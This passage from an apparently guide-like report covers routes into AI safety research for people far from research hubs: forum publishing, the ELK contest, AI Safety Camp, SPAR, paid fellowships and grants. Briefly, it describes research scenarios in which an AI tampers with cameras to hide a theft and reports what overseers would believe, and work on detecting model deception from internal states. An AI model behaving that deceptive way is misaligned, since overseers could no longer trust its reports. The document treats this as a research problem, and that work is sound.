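The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues gives reasons to doubt some of the early results. Researchers who applied sparse autoencoders to randomised models, which had learned nothing from data, sometimes got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A high score of the kind Cunningham and colleagues relied on therefore doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Simpler methods can also work better. In a test of controlling which language a model writes in, editing the model's activity directly scored 84.5, compared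 with 42.3 for a version using a sparse autoencoder. The two methods edited different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues still think sparse autoencoders can help researchers explore a model without knowing in advance what to look for.

Huben, one of the original authors, reported in *From AI to ZI* in March 2024 that sparse autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 board features in a model that plays Othello. Smith, another original author, received a $40,000 grant in 2024 for more work on sparse autoencoders, according to the Longterm Wiki database. Smith now studies a different type of network that may be easier to interpret.

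Contributing to this line of research has also become harder for people without an employer. In 2026 an independent researcher wrote in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* that properly testing one change to a sparse autoencoder could easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. That figure covers many runs, so it isn't directly comparable with the single hour on one graphics card in 2023. But a new method needs fewer tests to attract interest than an improvement to an established one, so volunteers with little money probably have their best chance of contributing while a method is new.

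## Online forums and open contests

The sparse autoencoder team posted their results on a public forum before a conference accepted the paper. Posting is free and requires no institutional affiliation, so a forum is the obvious first outlet for someone working far from a research hub.

### Publishing on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong, but moderators read every newcomer's first post and first comment before it goes live. In *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, they ask for a clear introduction and some sign that the writer knows what others have said on the subject. They are stricter with newcomers who write about AI, because so many people now join to write about it. When they reject something, they give a reason and show the text, without the writer's username, in a public Rejected Content section where others can check their judgement. When they opened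 that section, they advised newcomers to start with something short, in case a long first piece had a serious problem.

Readers' votes strongly affect how many people see a post. An upvote means that the voter wants to see more posts like it. Votes count for more when they come from users with more karma, the points users earn from other people's votes. Comments also have a separate agreement vote, so readers can upvote a good argument even if they reject its conclusion. Moderators also promote some posts, and users vote each year on the best posts of an earlier year.

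Living near a hub may help even with online forums. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to spend a month at Inkhaven, a residency in Berkeley run by the organisation behind LessWrong, where they had to publish every day. By the organisers' count, they wrote 212 of the site's 748 posts that month and averaged 50 karma per post, compared with about 28 for everyone else. Much of this could be a selection effect, since people who pay for a month of writing are probably keen writers who already have readers.

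The AI Alignment Forum runs on the same software as LessWrong, and everything on it also appears there. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, its guide for users. Members can post without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Non-members can wait for a promotion or submit a post directly. The administrators promise to decide on submissions within three days and to give at least a sentence of explanation if they reject one. The post appears on LessWrong in the meantime.

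To become a member of the Alignment Forum, a person usually needs several existing members to be excited about their work, and doing alignment research for a living isn't enough. *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an early account by an administrator, listed three ways to get invited: writing comments that members promoted, being someone whose name the administrator recognised from good alignment work, and attending certain events. The last two must have been easier for people at research hubs.

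One researcher complained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* of a long and opaque application process that ended in refusal. The researcher had co-written a survey of 70 papers that was on the forum but couldn't reply to comments on it. An administrator replied in the comments that the forum accepted hardly any applications. The forum has allowed direct submissions since August 2021, and people whose posts are promoted can now join the discussion of their own work, so membership matters much less to a remote researcher than it once did.

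### Text written by AI

LessWrong's moderators now receive about a dozen posts a day that they consider obviously AI-written. Chatbots may be directing some of these posters to the site. When one user asked several chatbots where to publish this kind of work, they all suggested LessWrong.

LessWrong's moderators tightened their rules on AI-written text in 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must now put any text that a language model wrote or substantially revised into a labelled block, even if a person wrote the first draft or edited the result. They may still use a model for research or light editing. Software scores each post for signs of AI writing and rejects those above a threshold, including posts by established users. A newcomer's post will probably not be approved if it consists mostly of labelled blocks.

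The moderators require labels on model-written text because readers treat a post as testimony. They thought that if an author claims to be confident of something, a reader should be able to ask why and get an answer from the person who holds the belief. Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected that he dictates his drafts, has a model tidy them and then edits the result. He thought readers would see a label and skip the text. Moderators answered that his posts were fine and that tidying dictation didn't require a label if the editing was light. But they didn't trust most users to judge how much a model had changed their meaning, and said that even some users with high karma got this wrong.

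These rules probably hurt people writing in a second language the most, because they have more to gain from heavy editing. Large amounts of AI text also hurt newcomers who write their own posts. On the Effective Altruism Forum, which has looser rules, a daily reader wrote in *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* that they wanted to give new users a chance, but had found that when a new user's long, complicated post had no votes, it was usually machine-written. In 2026 a newcomer to LessWrong can expect a decision from a moderator, but can't count on comments from researchers. Writing short posts and commenting usefully on other people's work is probably the best way to get researchers to comment.

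### Wei Dai's case for commenting

Some researchers treat commenting on forums as their main work. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), Wei Dai, an independent researcher, admitted he was embarrassed when people asked what he did all day, because he mostly commented on other people's posts. But his best ideas had come from mailing lists and forums, and they had brought him some recognition.

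Dai argues that someone who reads a post intending to comment on it soon notices what they don't know, and has a reason to learn it before asking a foolish question. For example, a contest on the forum led him to catch up on a line of research he hadn't been following. Replying to many people also brings together ideas from separate lines of work, which is how he came to updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice. It also shows him what other researchers already believe, so he can explain new ideas to them more efficiently. He finds commenting easy, more like play than work, but warns that others may not. He suggests that organisations consider paying people who do research this way.

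A researcher who broadly agreed with Dai replied that in many fields ideas are plentiful, and the useful contribution is to show that one of them works, which can take months of working alone. The researcher added that a long exchange in the comments may bring two people to agreement but leave a transcript that nobody else wants to read. The researcher still thought Dai's strategy suited alignment, which at the time lacked ideas more than papers. Dai answered that he wasn't recommending it for every field, and that people could just comment a little more.

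Dai's argument is weaker now than it was in 2019, because most safety research has become empirical and commenting can't replace running experiments. It is still strong for theory, and for remote beginners who have no colleagues to question. But Dai was judging the method by his own success, and people who commented for years without having a good idea are unlikely to write a post recommending it.

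### From a forum post to a standard method

In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist posted *interpreting GPT*, about an observation the author had "not seen made elsewhere". A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and its final step turns the last layer's output into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies this final step to an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. If h is the model's internal state after some layer, the lens computes

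p = softmax(W · N(h))

Here N is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the numbers in h, W converts the result into a score for every word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the predictions from the middle layers made intuitive sense.

The post included a notebook that let readers run the method themselves. In response to suggestions from two readers, nostalgebraist added a section that cleared up some of the confusion the original post had ended with. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models, along with a variant that worked much better on some of them.

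*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) then tested the method more thoroughly and found it unreliable, with no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example, it produced nothing interpretable from a version of GPT-Neo before layer 21. One problem is that layers may represent the same feature differently, while the model's final step can read only the last layer's representation. The tuned lens therefore learns a small translation for each layer and applies it before the final step. Lecturers teach the original method, and researchers still use it, for instance to study how the position of relevant information in a long prompt affects a model's predictions.

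Papers cite the logit lens post as "nostalgebraist, 2020", as they would a journal article. Nobody needs to know where nostalgebraist lives or works to use the method, so the case shows that a forum post can have influence without an institution behind it. But the case is far from typical. The Alignment Forum had about 2,000 posts by 2021, and very few of them can have produced a standard tool. The logit lens was also easy to adopt because it took a few lines of code and worked on a model anyone could download.

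### Contests judged on written entries

In a contest, unlike on a forum, someone has agreed to read every stranger's entry. The best-known example in AI safety is the 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a large foundation, explained the problem in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. In the imagined scenario, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A robber, or the AI itself, might tamper with the cameras so that the diamond still seems to be there after it is gone. The task is to train the AI to tell the truth about the diamond.

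Rewarding an AI for answers that look right to people could produce one that reports what it knows, but it could just as well produce one that reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. Entrants proposed ways to train the first kind, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for a case in which each proposal would fail. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, later entries also had to handle any counterexample ARC had already posted. Entering took time and careful thought, but no computing budget.

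The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 16% of proposals won a full prize, which is a high rate for an open contest. Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours on his proposals and would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board.

The contest produced less new research than these sums might suggest. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that most submissions explored approaches the organisers had already considered. That may be encouraging for the entrants, some of whom had worked out in a few weeks what specialists had already thought of. But nobody solved the problem, and ARC kept working on it.

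Some of the winners were already established. *ELK contest submission* describes a winning proposal by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, whom Rohin Shah of DeepMind advised. ARC's list of successful entrants also includes Hoagy Cunningham, later the first author of the sparse autoencoder paper. The contest may have helped start his career, but he might have done this work anyway. Nobody seems to have published data on what all the winners did next.

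The contests were partly meant to recruit researchers. Karnofsky wrote that ARC worried about good candidates ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* gives hiring as the foremost reason for another contest's prize. That contest did not promise mentorship, partly because its organiser wanted to find people who could work with little guidance.

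Losing entrants sometimes learned something too. One asked in the comments on the ELK results whether it would help to train many AIs and then pick out the honest one, reasoning that honest AIs would be rare and would therefore stand out. Someone replied that there are exponentially many ways to be dishonest, each forming its own small cluster, so being unusual wouldn't identify the honest one. The entrant agreed that the idea was a dead end, one that a beginner working alone might have spent months on.

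Contests are hard to keep going. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, received 40 entries in its first round, then 37, 12 and 10 in the next three. LessWrong's page on the prize mentions a lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time. A member of the LessWrong team noticed that every winner seemed either to work on alignment full-time or to have funding that allowed them to. Anyone could enter, but people with full-time jobs elsewhere had much less chance of finishing a strong entry.

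Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, ran a contest to find arguments against its own views on AI. In 2023 it paid $50,000 for each of two winning essays. One, by Quintin Pope, argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI systems will suddenly outgrow their safety training. Pope had also posted a version on LessWrong. Most such contests run only once, so few people can plan their work around them.

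### Forum posts or peer-reviewed papers

The Alignment Forum's founders thought a good forum could do more for a young field than journals. Posts appear immediately, many readers judge them, and anyone can link to them. The best argument for forums may be that they give newcomers access to the field. Before 2018, a newcomer often had to talk to a few researchers in person to learn what they were working on, because much of it wasn't written down clearly. On a forum, newcomers can read about the work and reply to it.

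There is some evidence that this has helped. In 2020 Coefficient Giving surveyed about 200 people whose work on catastrophic risks it thought promising. LessWrong did better on estimated impact per dollar than 80,000 Hours and the Effective Altruism Forum. But a staff member who worked on the survey cautioned that respondents were likely to be people who had benefited, and that the survey was bad at detecting harm. The survey also doesn't show how much of LessWrong's impact came from reading the site and how much from publishing there.

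The best argument for papers is that somebody has to check them. A forum post can collect hundreds of votes without anyone rerunning the experiment, and its readers often share the author's assumptions. Researchers had used the logit lens for over two years before the tuned lens paper documented how often it failed. Peer review doesn't guarantee that anyone will rerun the experiment either, but reviewers can insist on comparisons that a blogger may skip. The researcher who replied to Dai usually found papers more informative than blog posts in the same area. Papers also reach academics and employers who don't read LessWrong.

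Peer review also helps people who are unknown at the research hubs, because many machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. LessWrong shows the author's name at the top of the post and gives established users' votes more weight. But a paper takes months and usually needs more experiments, which is hard on someone living off savings. For empirical work, it seems most sensible to post early results and then write a paper if they hold up, as the sparse autoencoder team did. A short theoretical argument may never need a paper, unless its author wants an academic job.

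## Remote research fellowships and project programmes

On a remote fellowship, a more experienced researcher can point out mistakes early in a project, whereas someone who posts on a forum or enters a contest gets feedback only after finishing the work, if at all. AI Safety Camp and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) offer this kind of supervision online to large numbers of people. AI Safety Camp began in 2018 and now runs online for three months a year. According to an early call for applications, SPAR began as a joint effort of student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024, has since taken it over.

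### How the two programmes form teams

AI Safety Camp first recruits project leads, who need a research idea and some research experience. The organisers help the leads they accept turn their ideas into plans, then publish the plans. Prospective team members can apply to particular projects or fill in one general form for all of them. Each lead reads the applications, chooses a team and directs the work. For the eleventh edition, the camp took applications until 23 November 2025, and the teams worked from January to April 2026. AI Safety Camp reports that the edition had 27 public projects.

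SPAR's mentors are researchers who want help with their own work. SPAR usually accepts mentors with at least as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, and the more junior ones have to propose something close to what they already study. Mentors set their own application questions and can take several mentees or none. Mentees don't need research experience. SPAR announced that its spring 2026 mentors came from Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and many universities, among other places. For that round, SPAR took mentors' proposals in November and early December 2025 and mentees' applications until 14 January. The research ran from 16 February to 16 May.

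Both programmes are part-time, so people can keep a job or stay at university. The camp expects ten hours a week and a weekly meeting from every team member. SPAR mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week, and their mentors spend 2 to 10 hours supervising them. A mentor who spends two hours a week supervising four mentees has half an hour for each. SPAR requires regular written reports, which should reveal a stalled project even when the mentor is busy.

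At AI Safety Camp, the amount of supervision depends heavily on the project lead. The camp's account of its tenth edition, in early 2025, includes a project led by Abram Demski, an established theorist. He lectured on his research most weeks and also met each of his four team members individually. Two of them became co-authors of his paper. Another project in the same edition, on interpreting models that predict sequences of numbers, had 23 people. Its lead would have needed 11 hours a week to spend half an hour alone with each of the others.

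Neither programme pays its participants. SPAR projects can apply for up to $30,000 for research expenses such as computing, but Kairos' *Head of SPAR*, a job advert, mentions stipends only as something the new head might pursue. Remote programmes usually seem to be unpaid. A student who applied to several programmes for the winter of 2026 compared 13 of them in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). The ten that the student listed as in-person were all paid, while the three listed as online (SPAR, AI Safety Camp and MARS) were unpaid, although MARS begins with two weeks in Cambridge.

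SPAR ends with a Demo Day, a virtual conference where mentees present posters and short talks. In May 2025, SPAR added a career fair with organisations including METR, MATS and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Mentees living far from a hub could therefore show their work to possible employers without paying for a flight.

### Criticisms of the camp

The camp's projects vary in quality as well as size. One team in the tenth edition spent six weeks testing whether simple classifiers could detect deception from a language model's internal state. Its results, which it submitted to a workshop, agreed with a paper Apollo Research produced at about the same time. Another team found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation marks when it processes text, and submitted a paper to AAAI, a large AI conference. But a team studying the errors of sparse autoencoders got stuck training one of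 its tools, and a second experiment was inconclusive. Members of one non-research project handed out flyers in San Francisco and talked to thousands of people about the dangers of AI.

The organisers accept this variety on purpose because they think people have good reasons to disagree about which research is useful. Beginners need strong projects most but are less able than experienced applicants to recognise them.

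In a forum discussion of the camp, one researcher doubted that it made good use of experienced mentors' time, which the researcher considered a main reason for MATS's success. Among the papers that the organisers had listed as results of the camp, the researcher found only two from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop. An organiser replied that the camp looks for thoughtful project leads who may become well known later, and doesn't compete for well-known mentors. The organiser added that the camp doesn't aim for prestigious publications, and that a fair count would include forum posts, which bring the total to about 50 outputs.

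The reply about mentors is convincing for the camp's current design, because a lead whom MATS would not yet accept as a mentor takes nothing away from MATS by running a camp project. In earlier editions, teams chose their own topics and had outside mentors. Participants told an interviewer that most of these mentors put in few hours and mainly gave occasional advice and proofread. The same participants didn't mind being online and tended to think they would prefer it to meeting in person, though they hadn't tried both.

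The reply about papers is weaker. If publications count for little, the camp needs another way to show that its projects are good, and a list of 50 outputs doesn't do that. The critic compared a post by one camp team with one the critic had written in nine person-weeks, and estimated that the team had spent 24 person-weeks on something slightly worse. A member of the team put the figure at 12 to 15, and said the team were beginners who had spent much of that time learning the subject. The member had also found it hard to do research for ten hours a week alongside everything else. This drawback of part-time programmes is easy to overlook. A researcher who returns to a problem every few days has to spend part of each session remembering where they were.

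### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

If the camp exists mainly to bring people into the field, its results should show in what participants do next. The organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess this. Both of Arb's founders are camp alumni, so it was not a disinterested judge, and its assessment names one of them, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher the camp produced. Leech stepped back and appointed Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, as the main evaluator, but Holton's co-author, Misha Yagudin, had taken part in an early edition.

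Arb looked up 101 participants of the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all virtual and had ended long enough ago for careers to have changed. It found 21 people (21%) who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, assuming they might well have published anyway. That left 8 people (8%) who had plausibly changed direction after attending.

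Arb could have missed people, since anyone who took an engineering or policy job at a safety organisation and never published would not appear among the 21. It could also have counted too many, since some of the 8 might have entered the field another way, and Arb, like BlueDot, had no comparison group.

Arb also surveyed participants of all the camps and received 24 replies, from about a tenth of them. Four respondents (17%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it, so Arb also calculated the rate assuming the camp had converted none of the people who didn't reply, which gave 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb thought the 8% from its own search was the most reasonable figure, and estimated 5–10% for future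 camps, with 70% confidence.

Arb estimated the cost per new researcher by dividing the camp's annual budget by the number of people it expected the camp to turn into researchers. The organisers had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed 100 participants.

| Annual budget | Cost if 10% become researchers | Cost if 5% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
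| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The highest estimate is ten times the lowest, mostly because the budget varies by a factor of five. The conversion rate is much harder to know but varies only by a factor of two. If the true rate were the survey's 1.6%, each new researcher would cost about $37,000 on the small budget and $187,000 on the large one. If the camp deserved credit for all 21 first-time authors, the costs would fall to about $2,900 and $14,400. With the ninth camp's 130 team members, the highest figure in the table would be about $46,000.

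The budget also leaves out the participants' unpaid work. At ten hours a week for three months, 100 people put in roughly 13,000 hours, or between 1,300 and 2,600 hours for each new researcher. Much of that time produced research or taught people something, so it shouldn't all be counted as time spent on recruitment, but it is still a lot to ask of people who could be earning money.

On Arb's middle estimates of $12,000 to $30,000, the camp looks somewhat more expensive than BlueDot's 2022 course, which cost about £7,500 for each person the organisers credited it with bringing in. But BlueDot counted people working on AI safety roughly full-time, while Arb counted publications. Many people also take a course before joining a project, so the same person can count towards both programmes' totals. Adding up every programme's new researchers would therefore overstate the total.

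Arb found other benefits that matter to people outside the hubs. The typical respondent felt able to contact five people from the camp afterwards. Of the 20 people who answered a question about job applications, 14 had listed their camp work on one, and two believed it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job. Follow-up projects raised roughly $600,000 in outside grants and typically started with about $20,000. Arb also named people who later did well, including Fabien Roger, who joined Redwood Research. Holton had expected almost everyone to be on the way into the field already and was surprised to find clear exceptions.

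Arb tentatively concluded that paying for new researchers through the camp was slightly better than funding a typical safety project. It compared the camp's cost with about $53,000 for a year of grant-funded training, though grant recipients are often further along. Arb did not try to judge the quality of the alumni's research. Its conclusion also depends on whether the field lacks researchers or lacks money to pay them, which Arb could not settle.

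Some funders were not persuaded. LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* page lists a January 2024 appeal titled "This might be the last AI Safety Camp" and another a year later whose title begins "We don't want to post again", though the camp continued after both. According to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* page, alumni have founded 10 organisations and got 43 jobs in AI safety. These appear to be the camp's own figures.

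### SPAR's growth

Kairos (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving had granted it $50 million over two years for SPAR and its other programmes. All the figures below come from SPAR or Kairos.

| Round | Projects | Applicants | Mentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 45+ | not given | 160+ |
| Fall 2025 | 80 | not given | 309 |
| Spring 2026 | 130+ | about 2,400 | 400+ |
| Fall 2026 | not given | 6,000 | 500+ expected |

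According to Kairos, SPAR's 309 mentees in fall 2025 lived in 55 countries. SPAR had expected just over 200 mentees. In spring 2026, its website listed 137 projects.

If 400 of the 2,400 applicants got a place in spring 2026, the acceptance rate was about 17%. The student who compared programmes gave a rate of 18% for the previous round. With 6,000 applicants and 500 places, the rate in fall 2026 would be about 8%, roughly what the student had heard for MATS's winter round. An unpaid online programme may now be as hard to get into as a famous paid one. But Kairos says many of the additional applications are weaker, so a strong candidate's chances have probably fallen by less than half.

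Applicants can improve their chances by applying to several projects. For fall 2025, SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives an acceptance rate of 13% for people who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five, and 33% for six to ten. Some of this difference may arise because people willing to write ten applications are probably more determined. The choice of project also matters. One project received 249 applications that round and another received five. Mentors often want a narrow skill, such as knowledge of a particular programming tool, so a good candidate can easily apply to the wrong projects.

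The student spent eight hours applying to five projects and had two interviews, then received an email saying that none of the projects had accepted them. Both interviewers got in touch to ask what had happened, because they had wanted the student and had misunderstood how selection worked. After talking to Kairos, the student got a place. Other applicants may have lost places in the same way without finding out.

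Mistakes like this are not surprising in a programme that grew so fast with so few staff. Kairos had three employees in January 2026, shortly before more than 400 mentees began their projects, and it wrote in a job advert that SPAR "has outgrown the bandwidth currently available to it". Kairos has since grown to 12 people. It plans to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors, and to follow up more with mentees after their projects end. Mentors need this support because SPAR did not require mentoring experience in its call for the fall 2025 round, and someone who has never supervised anyone may find it especially hard to notice over a video call that a mentee is lost.

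### What SPAR's mentees do next

SPAR says that most of its projects lead to papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors, but it doesn't publish a count, and preprints vary widely in importance. It also lists publications at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and jobs in AI safety among past participants' achievements, without saying how many of either.

Kairos has a more careful figure for jobs, but it covers all of the organisation's programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants in full-time AI safety roles, and staff checked each case by hand. They found about 80 people at organisations that Kairos considers committed to AI safety. According to its job advert, Kairos had trained more than 1,000 people by then, so at most about 8% had such a job. Many of those trained had finished only recently or were still students, and Kairos calls its count conservative.

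This 8% is similar to Arb's figure for the camp, but Arb was looking for people who had changed direction, whereas Kairos counted everyone it could find with a suitable job. Kairos believes that a large share of the 80 owe their jobs mainly to its programmes, partly because many had no visible contact with other programmes. But people with a place on SPAR had less reason to look for another route, so having no other programmes on their CVs doesn't show that they would have given up without SPAR.

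Thomas-Walters recommends comparing narrowly accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones. This would suit SPAR, which turns away thousands of people a year and has told applicants that the difference between the two groups can be small. Kairos is building a shared database of consenting programme participants and job applicants, and hopes to use it to track the effects of such programmes. The database could make the comparison fairly easy.

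Kairos, which runs the largest remote programme in the field, doesn't think online projects are enough for everyone. After taking over a series of short in-person workshops, it concluded that these were the best method it knew for getting people who already understood the field to work in it full-time. This is the organisers' impression, and people who travel to a workshop may already be closer to changing careers. But Kairos has no obvious reason to understate what its remote programme can do.

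### Paid fellowships that allow remote work

A few paid fellowships in 2026 allow remote work, though some make it easier than others. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship for external researchers, with the first round running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows can work remotely or alongside other fellows at Constellation in Berkeley. They have OpenAI mentors and are expected to produce substantial work, such as a paper or dataset, by the end.

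The Brazilian magazine Exame reported further details from the application form in *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026). Fellows work full-time for $3,850 a week, or about $80,000 over the period, and get up to $15,000 a month of computing. OpenAI recommends working in person because it makes collaboration with mentors easier. The form also restricted eligibility to people with certain American student and exchange visas that allowed them to work, though OpenAI said it might approve others case by case. Someone in Lagos without such a visa would need an exception even to work from there, so the remote option seems likely to help people elsewhere in the United States more than people abroad.

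Remote fellows have the same formal access to OpenAI as those in Berkeley. All fellows receive API credits but have no access to the company's internal systems. Remote fellows miss the daily company of other fellows and the chance to meet people at Constellation. The lack of internal access also limits what any fellow can study. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI announced the programme hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. Outside researchers could not take over any of those teams' work that depended on seeing models before release.

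According to MATS, its summer 2026 programme ran for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on each mentor's preference. Applicants who couldn't move therefore needed a mentor willing to work remotely, which ruled out some projects. MATS accepted people of all nationalities, and about half of its fellows were international.

MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals and travel. The stipend came to $1,250 a week, about a third of OpenAI's. Housing and meals are worth little to someone who stays at home, so a remote fellow's package was less generous than an in-person one unless living costs at home were low. Each fellow also had a research manager, a staff member who supports them alongside their mentor. About three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension. For its autumn programme, MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month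 and raised the computing budget to $8,000 a month.

The extra support may matter more than the difference in pay. A SPAR mentee whose mentor stops replying can turn only to a small central staff responsible for hundreds of other mentees, whereas a MATS fellow has a named person to ask. Remote fellows probably need this support most, since they can't walk over to their mentor's desk.

Other well-paid programmes still require people to move. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, which runs only in Berkeley, pays $8,400 a month for five months and provides about $15,000 a month for research. The student who got into SPAR after the mistaken rejection later accepted a place on Astra, partly to work in Berkeley.

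## Grants for independent researchers

When a fellowship ends, people without a job offer who want to continue their research often apply for a grant. The grant pays them to follow their own plan for a few months or a year, usually wherever they live. An upskilling grant pays a person to study or train for research rather than to deliver a result. For years the Long-Term Future Fund was a major source of both kinds of grant. It was a pool of donations run by a few people who mostly had other jobs in AI safety. According to EA Funds, its parent organisation, it made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million. In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it.

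### From application to decision

Applications are short. Applicants to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* send a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and any university transcripts. The form for BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* takes about 45 minutes to complete. Applicants link to their best work, set milestones and explain how their plan could help prevent a catastrophe. BlueDot may ask an expert or a referee about promising applications, and it interviews some applicants.

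At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigated each application and others could then vote on it. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a split vote over Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for newcomers to the field. The investigator strongly supported the grant and two other managers weren't convinced, but it passed. The fund tended to approve grants when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because it wanted occasional big successes and thought consensus was a poor way to find them. This practice helps unusual applicants, including remote ones, if at least one manager is excited about their work.

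Applicants can more easily excite a fund manager who already knows their work. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, found Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research too dense to assess directly, but he recommended $100,000 over two years for her based on good references and comments of hers that he had seen online. He disagreed with the direction of Alexander Turner's research but still recommended $220,000 for a year of it, partly because Turner had been insightful in online discussions and private conversations. Anyone can join the online discussions, but the private conversations are much easier to have at a hub. The fund also said that almost all its grantees were already closely involved in effective altruism or the neighbouring communities concerned with humanity's long-term survival, which suggests how much these connections mattered.

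Getting a grant became much harder in 2023. A desk rejection, in the fund's figures below, is a refusal without a full review.

| Period | Grants paid | Total paid | Accepted | Accepted, leaving out desk rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | 37.4% | 50% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36 million | 19.3% | 23.7% |

The average grant stayed at about $37,000 to $38,000, so the fund saved money by making fewer grants. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while donations fell after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been large donors. The managers set a higher bar for grants at the end of 2022, and by their ratings, 28% of the grants they made earlier that year would have fallen below it.

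In mid-2023 the fund also put on hold about 40% of the grants that met its standard for funding. One April applicant complained publicly that they had emailed twice in four months and heard nothing. A manager then apologised and sent an answer. The delay was unusual, since the median response time had been 29 days, but an applicant who knew one of the managers could have asked them directly.

### How much a grant pays

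Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, said that a manager usually set a stipend, especially for a new grantee, by estimating what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry where they planned to live, and taking 70% of it. For someone who could earn $150,000 in industry, this came to about $105,000. If the applicant had requested roughly the calculated amount, the fund paid what they had asked for. Otherwise the manager considered changing it, and was more likely to lower a high request than to raise a low one.

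The fund wanted to pay enough that good people wouldn't all choose industry, but not so much that it attracted people looking for easy money with little supervision. When a reader asked why the fund didn't match academic salaries, another answered that professors also get prestige and job security, which a fund can't offer.

Grantees pay for things that an employer would normally cover. Habryka thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Without this adjustment, a stipend at 70% of an industry salary is worth 50–58% of that salary.

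The rule also affects people who live far from a hub. Because the fund based grants on local salaries, a grantee who moved somewhere cheap didn't receive a Bay Area income. An applicant who didn't know what other grantees were paid could also ask for too little and receive only that amount.

### Payment, reports and the next application

Some applicants can't receive a grant because of where they live, even if reviewers approve their application. BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China. Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026 to coordinate donors, accepts applications from anywhere but warns that sending money to India or Russia is nearly impossible. A researcher in India replied that Indian law restricts foreign donations but exempts payment for services in the ordinary course of business, so a research contract might work where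 a grant would not. Habryka said his experience was mostly with grants and promised to look into it. Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from any country.

Grantees may end up with less money than they expected. BlueDot pays its Rapid Grants, which cover requests of up to $20,000, in a single payment, and the recipient pays any transfer and exchange costs. BlueDot describes its larger career grants as fellowships that create no employment relationship, and tells recipients to get their own tax advice.

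BlueDot expects people on career grants to send weekly updates, join regular calls and submit a final report. Grantees who find a full-time job return what they haven't spent. Coefficient Giving requires recipients to report any other income during the grant and may then change the grant's amount or length. This rule is reasonable for the funder, but it means part-time work may not give a grantee much extra financial security.

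Grantees who want to continue have to apply again. The Long-Term Future Fund paid Logan Smith, one of the sparse autoencoder researchers, $40,000 every six months for two years. Turner received about $30,000 a year from 2020 to 2022 before his much larger grant in 2023. Others were refused renewal, including Richard Möhn.

Short grants leave little time to produce something worth renewing. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks, so someone with a six-month grant has to reapply after about four and a half months to avoid a gap in funding. Lightcone Commons is slower for now. It closed its first round on 23 August 2026, planned to announce its recommendations by 23 October, and expects most recipients to get the money within a month after that, or later if they are outside the United States. Someone who applied a day after the deadline would wait until January for an answer. Habryka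 hopes to move to monthly rounds in 2027 and to make some grants within two weeks.

### A year's budget in London and Buenos Aires

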